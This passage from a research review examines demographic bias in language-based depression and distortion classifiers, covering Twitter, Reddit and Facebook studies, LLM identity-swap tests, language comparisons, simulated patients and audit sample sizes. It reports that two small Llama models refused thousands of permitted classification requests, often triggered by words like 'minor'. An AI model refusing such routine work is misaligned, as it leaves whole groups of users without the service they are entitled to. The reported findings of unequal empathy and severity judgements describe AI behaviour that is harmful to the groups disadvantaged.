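In Multitask, misclassified users produced 95% of what men of colour wrote about the boy band One Direction, compared with between 2% and 16% in the other three groups. Nearly all of the men's writing on the band came from users labelled depressed, so the errors were probably missed cases of depression. Multitask included so few men of colour that one or two fans could account for the result. Misclassified users also produced almost 100% of what men of colour wrote on a pop-culture topic that the topic model associated with women of colour, so some of these "men"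 may have been women.

Many of the topics linked to errors were about events of the time, such as fan votes for music awards. They have no plausible connection with depression and would be little help in classifying tweets from another year. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that such topics cause the classifier to make errors, and that small groups are affected most because they have too few examples to correct a false pattern. This explanation also fits the reversal between the datasets, which contain different fans from partly different years.

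The same analysis offers some evidence about dialect. One CLPsych topic consists mainly of words that the researchers recognised as African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Among women of colour, misclassified users wrote 58% of the text on this topic, compared with 10–25% in the other groups. Aguirre and Dredze think the classifier had too few examples of the dialect and gave it too much weight.

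But the topic includes general internet slang such as "smh" ("shaking my head"), and the analysis doesn't separate dialect from the writer's age or subject matter. The researchers also found African American English and Arabic topics among the White women in Multitask, so the program may have inferred some users' race wrongly. A cleaner test would use self-reported race and compare a classifier's errors on Black users who write in the dialect with its errors on Black users who don't.

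### Women and men on Reddit

Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*, used self-reported gender instead of inferring it. They collected the 2019 posts of people who had used the Reddit forums AskMen and AskWomen, where users can attach a tag stating their gender. They counted users as depressed if they had also posted in the site's depression forum that year. After sampling to get similar numbers of cases and controls, they had 721 depressed men, 613 depressed women and 1,532 controls.

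In one study, a depression classifier trained only on men and another trained only on women both did better on men. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707. The errors on women seemed to be mainly false alarms.

The difference that Sherman and colleagues call substantial could be due to chance. The test sets contained only about 308 men and 265 women, and the margin of error for a gap between groups of that size is roughly 0.07 to 0.08.

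The labels could also produce such a gap. Sherman and colleagues point out that someone who writes to the depression forum for advice about a friend counts as depressed in this dataset. If women did this more often than men, their labels would contain more errors and a classifier would score worse on them, however well it recognised depression. The study has no data on whether they did.

Comparing individual words is more informative. Words such as "feel", "sleep", "alone", "I", "me" and "my" indicated depression in both women and men. But "my mum" indicated depression in men and its absence in women, while "my son" did the reverse. A single classifier for both genders has to give "my mum" one weight, which will be wrong for women, men or both. This is aggregation bias, and adding more posts from either gender wouldn't remove it.

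The gender gap does not appear in every dataset. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.827 on 1,799 test samples from women and 0.825 on 1,238 from men, with false negative rates of 24% for women and 26% for men. On a smaller second dataset, the AUC was slightly higher for women (0.784) than for men (0.752). Together, the studies give little reason to expect depression classifiers to work better for the same gender in every dataset.

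### Black and White Facebook users

The most careful comparison by race uses self-reported race and questionnaire scores rather than announced diagnoses. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited Black and White English speakers in the United States through the survey company Qualtrics. Participants completed the PHQ-9 and let the researchers collect their Facebook posts.

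Of the 2,179 people who did so, Rai and colleagues removed 58 who had written fewer than 300 words and eight who gave their gender as "other". Only 438 of those with enough text were Black, so the researchers selected 434 Black and 434 White participants, matched by gender and age group. About three-quarters were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, which indicates mild symptoms. The two groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 14,300 words for White participants and 12,600 for Black participants.

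The researchers trained one model on the White participants and another on the Black participants. Each model predicted PHQ-9 scores from words and short phrases, 102 LIWC categories, and 2,000 topics. The researchers tested both models on held-out participants from each group and measured the correlation r between predicted and actual scores.

The correlations in the table are theirs. The last two columns follow from them and the group size n = 434. For the 95% interval, one converts r to

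z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converts the two results back. The share of variance explained is r².

| Trained on | Tested on | r | 95% interval | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | White participants | 0.392 | 0.31 to 0.47 | 15.4% |
| White participants | Black participants | 0.132 | 0.04 to 0.22 | 1.7% |
| Black participants | White participants | 0.204 | 0.11 to 0.29 | 4.2% |
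| Black participants | Black participants | 0.126 | 0.03 to 0.22 | 1.6% |

The model trained on White participants explained about nine times as much of the variation among White participants as among Black ones. Training on Black participants did not help. The gap between 0.392 and 0.126 is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Rai told Science News (*Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*) that the team had repeated the experiment many times because they suspected a mistake.

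Suppose a screening service used a model with such correlations to contact the fifth of each group with the highest predicted scores. If the scores followed bell curves, the service would reach about 38% of the most depressed fifth of White users and 25% of the most depressed fifth of Black users. Picking people at random would reach 20% of each. The model is barely better than chance for Black users, and it would also miss most of the White users who need help.

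### Pronouns and race

Rai and colleagues also found that, across the whole sample, people with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I", "me" and "my" more and "we" less. When they analyzed Black and White participants separately, the link with "I" held only for White participants. Black participants used these words more than White participants did, whatever their scores. Their use varied from person to person about as much as White participants' use did, so a lack of variation does not explain why the link was absent.

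A classifier that relied on "I" could therefore score Black users who aren't depressed too high, because Black participants use the word more in general. It could also miss worsening depression in Black users, because their use of "I" might not increase.

Aguirre and colleagues had found a similar pattern on Twitter. In CLPsych, depressed people of colour were no more likely than controls to use first-person pronouns, and in Multitask the same was true of men of colour. But Aguirre and colleagues counted "I" and "we" together. If people use "I" more and "we" less when depressed, as Rai and colleagues found, combining the two hides part of the change. The groups were also small, which would make a real difference hard to detect.

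Other signs of depression were more consistent across groups. In Multitask, depressed users wrote more anxiety words than controls in all four groups. Rai and colleagues found 23 topics expressing negative emotion that were linked to depression across their sample. For five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, the link appeared in White participants but not in Black ones. For the other 18, they found no significant difference by race.

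"No signs of depression in Black users' language" is therefore too strong a summary. The two correlations for Black participants in the table are small, but both intervals exclude zero.

### Why did prediction fail for Black users?

One possibility is that the PHQ-9 measures depression less well in Black people. Noise in a questionnaire weakens any correlation with its scores:

observed r = r with a perfect questionnaire × √reliability

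Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If noise alone reduced a correlation from 0.392 to 0.126, the PHQ-9's reliability among Black participants would be about a tenth of its reliability among White participants, since (0.126 / 0.392)² ≈ 0.10. Such a large difference is implausible, and Rai and colleagues cite two studies, one of students and one of American adults, in which the questionnaire worked similarly across racial groups.

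A narrower range of PHQ-9 scores among Black participants would also weaken the correlation, because there would be less variation to predict. Rai and colleagues report the spread of scores only for the two groups together, so their figures do not rule this out.

The researchers matched Black and White participants only on age and gender, so the two groups may still have differed in income, education or what they used Facebook for. Those differences may also have affected the results, although the researchers write that their matched design rules out other variables.

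Small training sets alone cannot explain the gap, because both groups had the same number of people and a similar amount of text. But a small sample would be a bigger problem for Black participants if they express depression in more varied ways. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (2024), a letter to the journal, Julian De Freitas points out that Black Americans differ considerably among themselves in education, economic status, family structure, cultural identity and reactions to racism. Training on several thousand Black participants would test this explanation. If the correlation then rose well above 0.13, that would mean their language does contain signs of depression, but 434 people were too few for the model to learn them.

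Another letter, *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024), points out that the model trained on Black participants did better on White participants (0.204) than on Black ones (0.126), although models usually do best on the kind of people they were trained on. Wang argues that neither an absence of signs of depression nor a different set of signs would explain this, and that missing experimental details, such as sample sizes, cast doubt on the results.

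This objection is weaker than it looks. The difference between 0.204 and 0.126 is only about 1.2 times its standard error, and chance often produces a difference that large. The published p-values are also consistent with test groups of 434 people, the size that the matching procedure implies. Even if the difference is real, it could arise because both groups share some signs of depression but White participants show them more consistently.

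Both letters also criticise the use of BERT, an older language model. Besides their word-based models, Rai and colleagues trained models on BERT's numerical representations of the posts. With these, the correlation fell to 0.347 for White participants and 0.058 for Black participants when each group had its own model. Wang notes that the researchers used BERT without further training it for the task, which usually gives worse results. De Freitas adds that BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia, while newer models are trained on a much wider range of text that probably includes more by Black writers.

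A better model might well raise the scores, but the racial gap also appeared in the models built on word and phrase counts. Those counts came from the participants' own posts, so they did not depend on what BERT had learned from books. Weak features could explain the gap only if they were much weaker for Black participants' writing than for White participants'.

Rai and colleagues suggest that Black people may show depression through signs the study did not examine, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. If Black participants had commonly used a distinct vocabulary for depression, the model trained on them should have predicted their scores better than the model trained on White participants. The two did about equally badly, at 0.126 and 0.132. A distinct vocabulary could still be part of the explanation if its words were too rare for a model to learn from 434 people.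 Tone and speed also remain possible, but a program can't measure them from Facebook posts.

The last explanation is that depressed Black users kept their distress out of public posts. De Freitas considers Facebook a poor place to look for it because many people fear being judged there. Depression in Black people can also be linked to experiences of racism, he says, which they would rather discuss in private. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, who co-wrote the Facebook study, told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the exact reason was unknown but differences in self-disclosure might contribute.

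Some research on private messages fits this account. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* cites a study in which people's text messages were more useful than their tweets for detecting depression. In another study it cites, people with more symptoms used "I" more often, but only in messages to close contacts. Its description of these studies gives no results by race, so they support the general idea that depression is less visible in public posts, but they don't show whether this is especially true for Black users.

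A recent experiment suggests how selective posting could affect pronoun use. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive*, randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" slightly more among those who wrote about a sad event (r = 0.15), but there was no significant link among those who wrote about a happy one (r = −0.05).

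If Black Facebook users posted mostly about good times and White users posted about both good and bad ones, use of "I" would correlate with depression only in the White group, even if both groups wrote about sad events in the same way. This would also fit Black participants' frequent use of "I", since people can write a lot about themselves without mentioning anything painful. But nobody has shown that the two groups posted about different kinds of events, and only about 10% of the students in the experiment were Black.

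Reluctance to disclose, perhaps combined with too small a sample, seems the most plausible of these explanations. Researchers could test it by collecting public posts and private messages from the same Black and White participants. If the messages predicted PHQ-9 scores equally well in both groups, a clinic would have a reason to stop using public posts for screening. If the gap remained, private text would not solve the problem.

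### Results since then

Later results are mixed. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) includes a test of a large language model on people from three groups. With one worked example in the prompt, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on cases and non-cases) was 0.84 for African Americans, 0.69 for Hispanic people and 0.66 for White people. Its accuracy was highest for African Americans with every prompt the researchers tried.

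The differences were statistically significant, but the reported statistics imply 20 scores for each group, which look like repeated runs rather than individual people. Repeating a test on the same people measures how stable the model is, so it can't establish whether the ranking would hold for other people.

The classifier in *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* scored lowest on Hispanic people and close to its overall figure on the other ethnic groups. Participants reported their own ethnicity, which avoids the errors of inferring it with a program, but the researchers doubt that such broad categories capture much about how a person's background affects their language.

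Depending on the study, the group with the worst results was women of colour, men of colour, Black people, Hispanic people or White people. The studies used different text, labels and scores, and several had very few people in their smaller groups. They do not show that any one group will always get the worst results.

Transgender and non-binary people are almost entirely missing from these comparisons. Aguirre and colleagues used a program that could only label people male or female, although they cite evidence that people outside these categories often have higher rates of depression. Sherman and colleagues had no reliable way to identify non-binary users, and they excluded the 59 people they found who had used both male and female tags.

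The eight Facebook users who chose "other", whom Rai and colleagues excluded, were too few to give a useful error rate. Even if all eight had been depressed and a classifier had missed two, the true false negative rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

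## Do large language models remove the problem?

Rai and colleagues had posts from only 434 Black participants to train a depression classifier on. A large language model such as GPT-4 can do the task without such a training set. Its developer has already trained it on a very large amount of text, so a clinic can describe depression or mind reading in a prompt, add a patient's message and ask for a judgement. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the prompt contains no labelled examples.

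The argument for large language models is that a zero-shot classifier has no task-specific training set, so it can't inherit bias from one. It won't have learned from a few hundred Twitter users, for example, that boy-band fans are more likely to be depressed. Its training text is also far more varied than any mental-health dataset, which is why De Freitas expected newer models to handle Black writers' posts better than BERT did. This is an advantage because many errors in earlier studies seem to come from chance patterns in small datasets.

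The text used to train a large language model is also a sample of writers, and much of it comes from the web. However large it is, it leaves out people who never write about their depression online. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish everything they train on, so outsiders can't compare the writers in the training text with a clinic's patients.

The datasets used to test large language models have a similar weakness. *Mental-LLM* (2023), a study of language models on mental-health tasks, lists among its limitations that its datasets came mainly from Reddit and included too little demographic information to compare groups. A high score on such data shows that a model can classify Reddit posts. Some test posts may also have been in the model's training text, which would raise its score without making it better at classifying a new patient's messages.

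Huge training collections also don't cover all languages equally well. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on general health questions in 15 languages. One test told the models not to answer if they were unsure, and measured how often they declined rather than answering wrongly. Every model did worst in the group of languages with the least available text (Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali). DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali and 84% in this group, while the small model Phi-4-mini fell from 91% to 25%. These questions were not about mental health, but a depression classifier built on the same models could well have the same gap.

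### Adding an identity to a text

Because most datasets do not record who the writers are, researchers often add an identity themselves. They take a post, state that its writer is a Black woman or an elderly man, for example, and check whether the model's answer changes. This produces many comparisons from little data. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which tests models on decisions in psychiatric care, turns 183 prompts into 2,562 by varying the patient's gender, age and ethnicity.

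In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on two mental-health datasets. They followed the design of a 2024 study that added 60 identities to texts from eight datasets, six of them from Reddit. Of the ten language models in that study, GPT-4 had the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and larger models tended to be less biased. Mekky and colleagues tested eight newer models. The task in CAMS, one of their two datasets, is to identify the cause of a problem described in a social-media post. The other dataset, SAD, consists of short messages about everyday sources of stress, although *HALF* labels the task "suicide risk detection". Neither dataset measures depression or cognitive distortions.

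The table shows F1 scores for SAD on a scale from 0 to 100. The last four columns give the change after the researchers added one fact about the writer.

| Model | F1, no identity | Western | Arab | Minor | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.3 | −1.03 | −0.83 | −2.12 | −0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | −0.51 | −0.65 | −1.40 | −0.01 |
| o4-mini | 63.1 | −0.86 | −0.75 | −1.65 | −0.31 |
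| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9 | −1.21 | −1.33 | −2.87 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 60.5 | −7.21 | −13.62 | −35.46 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59.8 | −11.00 | −16.63 | −34.65 | −6.48 |

The large models' scores moved by less than three points. The two small Llama models lost far more, mainly because they refused to answer. On this dataset, the 3B model refused over 6,200 times and the 8B model over 9,900 times. Words such as "minor" and "teenager" triggered many of the refusals. Mekky and colleagues attribute the refusals to inconsistent safety filters rather than demographic bias, but acknowledge that refusing some groups more often is a form of discrimination. A classifier that refuses to assess minors would be useless on a forum for 8- to 18-year-olds such as De Kindertelefoon's.

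*HALF*'s fairness score counts any departure from the result without an identity, even if the change is the same for every group. On CAMS, GPT-4.1 had the worst fairness score of the eight models. It lost between 1.7 and 2.8 points whichever identity the researchers added, but its results for men and women differed by only 0.1 points, and those for Western, Arab and Asian writers by at most 0.3. Mentioning any identity seems to have made the model slightly worse at the task, rather than making it treat one group worse than another.

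F1 can also stay stable while individual answers change, since new mistakes on some texts may cancel out corrections on others. *HALF* reports that in a separate test on résumés, changing only the applicant's identity reversed 9.1% of Claude 4's decisions to accept or reject, but it gives no such figure for its mental-health results.

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied identity swaps to replies in emotional-support conversations. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six models specialised for health or mental health. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 0 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and helpfulness. GPT-5.1's average rating differed by at most 0.04 between groups, while that of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, differed by 0.25 between racial groups.

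Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5.1 is much more stable. But its replies averaged 4.95 out of 5 on the same type of task, compared with 3.55 for Meditron3-70B, so there was almost no room for its ratings to differ between groups. A stricter judge might have found larger differences between GPT-5.1's replies.

### Why a model can pass and still miss more people in one group

An identity-swap test keeps a text's wording the same and changes only the stated identity. In real use, the wording differs as well. If f(x, g) is the model's answer to text x with stated identity g, the swap test asks whether

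f(x, A) = f(x, B)

for the same text x. A test on natural text asks instead whether the model meets equalised odds on what each group really writes.

Suppose a depression classifier recognises clinical phrases such as "I feel hopeless" but not "I'm tired of everybody". If 80 of 100 depressed people in group A use the clinical phrases, but only 40 of 100 in group B do, the classifier misses 20% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. A swap test would add "I am from group A" to all 200 texts, then replace it with "I am from group B". If the classifier ignores these sentences, it flags the same 120 texts both times and passes the test.

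The gap in this example has the same source as several that researchers have found in real data. Indian users of support forums used fewer clinical terms than Western users, and the link between depression and use of "I" held for White but not Black Facebook users. Adding "I am a Black woman" to a White woman's post does not reproduce either difference. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 remove linguistic cues to identity from their conversations, which helps isolate the effect of the stated identity but also removes much of what a test on natural text would measure.

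Failing a swap test is more informative than passing one, because only the stated identity has changed. A changed answer usually indicates bias when the task is detecting depression, but identity can be relevant evidence when the task is detecting cognitive distortions. A Black customer who writes "The guard thinks I'm here to steal" may have better grounds for that belief than a White customer who writes the same. A classifier that takes this into account would give different answers for the two customers and so fail a test that requires identical ones. Researchers would need to decide in advance which answers should stay the same, perhaps by asking people from the group concerned.

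### Both tests on one model

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on GPT-4. They measured the empathy of its replies to people asking for help, so the results concern support chatbots, not classification errors. For the swap test, they took 11 Reddit posts from which GPT-4 could not infer anything about the writer, and added either an explicit statement ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. A separate program then scored the replies for empathy.

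The scores varied slightly and in no consistent direction. With explicit statements, replies to the Black woman scored lower than those to the White woman (0.47 against 0.55), but replies to the Black man scored higher than those to the White man (0.52 against 0.49). With hints, replies to both women scored 0.50. Scores for crowdworkers' replies to the same posts varied more. When the posts contained hints, they ranged from 0.34 for the Black woman to 0.54 for the White man.

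On real posts, the differences were statistically significant. Replies to Black writers showed 2% to 15% less empathy than replies to White writers or those of unknown race (the paper's abstract gives 2% to 13%), and replies to Asian writers showed 5% to 17% less. A developer who relied on the swap test alone could have missed these differences.

Neither result is conclusive. The swap test used only 11 original posts, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and its largest gap, between the two women, is about as big as the gaps on real posts. The real posts differ in subject as well as in the writer's race, and a practical question may call for a less emotional reply than an account of a bereavement. GPT-4 inferred the writers' race from their posts. It agreed with a human reader on 94 of 100 posts, but the reader was guessing from the same text.

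Better tests on natural text need data from people who state their own race or gender and whose condition has been assessed. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) notes that public health datasets with demographic information are scarce because of ethical and privacy concerns. One of the paper's own datasets, of text messages between patients and health coaches, has only 60 test examples, too few to compare groups precisely.

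OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests. These may refuse less or recognise more ways of describing distress, but results for GPT-4 or Claude 4 can't show whether they do. A clinic would have to test the version it plans to use.

### The same post in two languages

A variant of the swap test changes the language of the text but keeps its meaning. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) compared English and Chinese prompts using GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both models answered questionnaires on stigma, with items such as whether asking a therapist for help would make one feel inferior. The average answer expressed more stigma in Chinese in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the remaining one was a tie.

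A model's questionnaire answers may have little effect on how it classifies patients, so Xu and Hu also tested the models on two practical tasks. The first was to find stigmatising remarks in conversations about a fictional person with mental-health difficulties. GPT-4o found 47% of them in English and 43% in Chinese, and Qwen3 found 55% and 44%. Both models missed more remarks in Chinese, but their precision was about the same in both languages.

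The second task was to sort social-media posts into four levels of depression severity. Accuracy was poor in both languages, between 42% and 45%, and differed by at most three percentage points. However, both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, while Qwen3 did so for 46 and 17. This difference was largest for moderate and severe depression. A service that used these models to decide whom to see first might therefore make Chinese-speaking patients wait longer.

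Xu and Hu suggest that a model's responses in each language reflect the social attitudes in that language's training text, and they cite research on stigma towards mental illness in East Asia. Translation could also explain the differences, because they machine-translated the posts from English, and a slightly flatter translation could make a desperate post seem milder. This is less likely because a second translation method gave results in broadly the same direction, although the size of the effects changed.

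The posts were originally written in English, as in the Dutch project's translated test set. The experiment can therefore show that a model applies different standards to the same content in two languages, but not how many depressed Chinese writers it would miss.

### Simulated patients

Researchers also use language models to invent patients. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested whether such patients resemble a real population. It used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, four low-cost models of the kind a large simulation project would probably choose. At least the first three now have successors.

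Each model received 120 descriptions of people that combined race, gender identity, income and relationship status. It answered several questionnaires 30 times as each person, under two ways of presenting the description, for 28,800 responses in all. One questionnaire was the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Keough compared the scores with those of American adults in NHANES, a national health survey, from 2005 to 2018. The table leaves out the transgender personas because the survey has no comparable figures.

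| PHQ-8 score | American adults | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1% | about 27% |
| 5–9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 or more (usual threshold for depression) | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| 20 or more (severe) | 0.6% | 0% |

The models simulated too many people with mild symptoms and too few with no symptoms, and none of the 14,400 simulated people in this comparison had severe depression. Every group that Keough could compare scored too high on average, by 2.8 to 5.5 points out of 24.

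Part of the excess comes from the study's design. The prompt resembled a screening appointment, where people tend to score higher than in a household survey. About half of the excess remained when the simulated scores were compared with published figures for primary care patients. Keough also gave the models the same description 30 times and asked for likely symptoms, so they were unlikely to produce a rare severe case. But asking for likely symptoms can't explain the high averages, because the most common score is 0 among real adults and was 8 among the simulated ones.

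Differences between racial groups also changed. Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey but 0.13 points lower in the simulation, though the latter difference could be due to chance. The smaller gap between Hispanic and White adults also disappeared, while the gap between Asian and White adults remained and may have grown.

All 16 severe scores in the audit belonged to transgender personas. Simulated transgender women averaged 10.1 points, compared with 7.4 for simulated cisgender women. Many transgender people have poor mental health, but without national PHQ-8 data nobody can say whether the models exaggerate it.

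Reading individual cases would not reveal these problems. Keough checked whether simulated people who scored 10 or more had also marked low mood or loss of interest, as a diagnostic rule requires, and 97.3% had. The test is easy, since about 90% would have passed if the models had filled in each answer independently of the others.

The answers were also unstable. Two responses to an identical prompt fell into different severity categories about a third of the time, and on opposite sides of the threshold of 10 about a fifth of the time. Setting randomness to zero made some models more consistent, but it could also hide the uncertainty by putting a borderline case on the same side of the threshold every time.

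### What this means for synthetic training data

Suppose a team generates 10,000 patients this way to train a depression classifier. A real sample of 10,000 adults would include about 60 with severe depression, but the generated one might include none. Generating 100,000 would not help if the model never produces such cases. The classifier would then have no examples of severe depression, the cases that are most important to detect.

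Synthetic patients are an even worse basis for a fairness audit. A team that looked for racial differences in Keough's simulated population would find little or no gap between Black and White people because the language model did not reproduce the real one. The team might then conclude that its system had nothing to correct for.

The team could explicitly ask for 60 severe cases, using survey figures to set the number for each group. This would correct the totals, but the model would still determine what severe depression looks like in each group. Keough found that which symptoms occur together also varied between groups, especially by income and gender identity. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points per group would leave those patterns unchanged.

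These results concern questionnaire answers, so they apply only indirectly to the generated sentences in datasets for distortion classifiers. But the experts who reviewed KoACD's labels judged its texts one at a time, much like the check that Keough's simulated patients passed, so they could have missed a bias in the dataset as a whole.

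## How can a dataset and its classifier be audited?

A subgroup audit measures a classifier's errors separately for each demographic or language group, as Aguirre and colleagues did for depression classifiers on Twitter. Before measuring errors, the auditor has to establish whom the classifier is for, find out where its data came from, and check that a label means the same thing in every group.

### Population, paperwork and reference figures

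The description of the target population has to be precise enough for an auditor to draw a sample. "People with depression" is too vague. With a description such as "adults on the waiting list of a Birmingham clinic who write to it in English through its app", an auditor knows whose messages to collect, and the clinic knows not to use the results to justify a version for teenagers.

The next step is to document the data. Sage and colleagues published a datasheet template with their survey of distortion research, plus a flowchart for checking a dataset's origin, consent and documentation before reuse. TherapistQA would fail the check on origin. Sage and colleagues also ask dataset creators to explain how annotators resolved disagreements, and ask anyone who tests a classifier to report its score for each type of distortion. Cao and colleagues assessed depression classifiers with PROBAST, a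 20-question checklist for prediction models covering participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. About 17% of the 47 studies they reviewed had not properly separated training data from test data. Auditors should check for this early, because testing a classifier on people it was trained on overstates its performance.

The auditor can then compare the dataset's make-up with a reference distribution. For a dataset of depressed people, the expected share of each group is

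(group's share of the population × its rate of depression) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Aguirre and colleagues used one national survey's finding that depression is 1.89 times as common in women as in men, and assumed that as many women as men use Twitter. Women should therefore make up 1.89 / 2.89, or 65%, of depressed Twitter users, so a dataset with equal numbers of women and men would under-represent women. In a sample of 475 people, chance alone could move the share of women by about four percentage points either way.

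Race is harder because the researchers' two surveys gave different results. One found no significant differences in depression between racial groups, while the other found it 1.25 times as common among White people as among other people. If 60% of Twitter users are White, the expected share of White people among depressed users is 60% by the first survey and 65% by the second. An auditor should report both figures. The Birmingham clinic could use its own waiting list as the reference, although the list leaves out people who never got a referral.

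### Do the labels mean the same thing in every group?

To check the labels of a distortion dataset, the auditor draws a random sample of texts from each group, including texts labelled undistorted, and has people relabel them without seeing the original labels. Some of these people should know the group's circumstances well.

A lower kappa for one group may reflect rarer distortions rather than worse labelling. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of texts correctly, whether or not the text is distorted, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of texts in any group, but kappa is 0.64 if half of the group's texts are distorted and only 0.39 if a tenth are. Counting how many distorted texts were labelled undistorted, and how many undistorted texts were labelled distorted, is therefore more useful than comparing kappa between groups.

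When the labels come from a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, the equivalent check is a test of measurement invariance. A questionnaire has this property if two equally depressed people from different groups give the same answers on average. In a simple version of the model,

answer to a question = τ + λ × severity + noise

where τ is the question's starting level and λ is how strongly its answers rise with severity. Statisticians test in stages. They check first that the questions measure the same underlying condition in each group, then that each λ is equal across groups, and then that each τ is. At each stage they fit the model with and without the requirement, and if the requirement makes the fit clearly worse, invariance fails there.

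Suppose night-shift workers score one point higher on each of the PHQ-9's questions about sleep and tiredness than office workers who are equally depressed. An office worker who scores 8 would then be as depressed as a night-shift worker who scores 10, the usual threshold for depression. Judged against these scores, a classifier that correctly ignored the effects of shift work would appear to miss cases among night-shift workers. Rai and colleagues cite studies in which the PHQ-9 worked similarly across American racial groups. Those studies are reassuring about race in the United States, but they don't show whether a translated version would work similarly across groups in another country.

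### How many people does an audit need?

Suppose a classifier misses 20% of cases in one group and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

true cases in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. Here that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. Only true cases count towards this number, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out, because nobody can miss a case that doesn't exist. If one person in ten is a case, the auditor has to assess about 2,900 people per group. Detecting a gap between 20% and 25% would take about 1,090 cases, or 10,900 people per group.

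The table lists some of the datasets in use and shows how many groups of 290 cases each could provide if its cases were split evenly and none were used for training.

| Dataset | Task | True cases | Groups of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLPsych | Depression | 475 | 1 |
| Multitask | Depression | 1,400 | 4 |
| Ali and colleagues' seven countries | Depression | 267 | 0 |
| TherapistQA | Distortion detection | about 1,590 | 5 |
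| Student journals (MH-C) | Mind reading | about 260 | 0 |

Even these figures are too optimistic. White women are over-represented in Multitask, so its smaller groups fall well short of 290, and TherapistQA has no record of who its writers are. Rai and colleagues had 434 people in each racial group. Two-thirds of each group would have had to be depressed to supply 290 cases, but the average participant had mild symptoms.

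Several texts by one person also count for less than the same number by different people. If each person contributes m texts, and the classifier's errors on one person's texts have a correlation of ρ, then n texts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten texts per person and a correlation of 0.1, 290 distorted texts are worth only 153. This matters for distortion classifiers, since the thousands of messages that Tauscher and colleagues studied came from 39 patients. Few racial or age groups among 39 people would be large enough to compare.

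### Small groups and intersections

A classifier can have acceptable error rates for women and for Black people and still fail Black women, so audits should also cover intersections of groups. The sample needed grows quickly as groups are combined. Four racial groups, two genders and three age bands make 24 combinations, which would need almost 7,000 true cases in total, or almost 70,000 people if one in ten is a case.

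No audit of a mental-health classifier has come near that size, and auditors who work with fewer people should report an interval for every error rate. If a classifier misses 6 of 30 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. Even with 290 cases in each group, a measured gap of 10 points between them has an interval of about 3 to 17 points. The bootstrap is one way to get such an interval. A program draws people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It does this at least a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

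Some groups are too small for any result to show whether a classifier treats them unfairly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as evidence of unfair treatment. It does this for the share of people a classifier selects, but the reasoning also applies to missed cases. If a classifier misses 40% of cases overall and a group contains only three cases, it would miss all three by chance 6.4% of the time, so even that result would not be significant at the 5% level.

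Comparing many small groups also exaggerates unfairness. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries, such as the largest difference between any two groups, are too high on average. Suppose a classifier misses exactly 20% of cases in every group, and the auditor has 30 cases from each. The gap between the lowest and highest measured miss rates will average about 15 percentage points with four groups and about 21 with eight.

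A verdict of "pass" or "fail" leaves out the uncertainty in an audit's result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings for the computation. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit of 0.05, 6 changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. An auditor should call a result undecided when its interval includes the limit.

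### When nobody recorded the writers' groups

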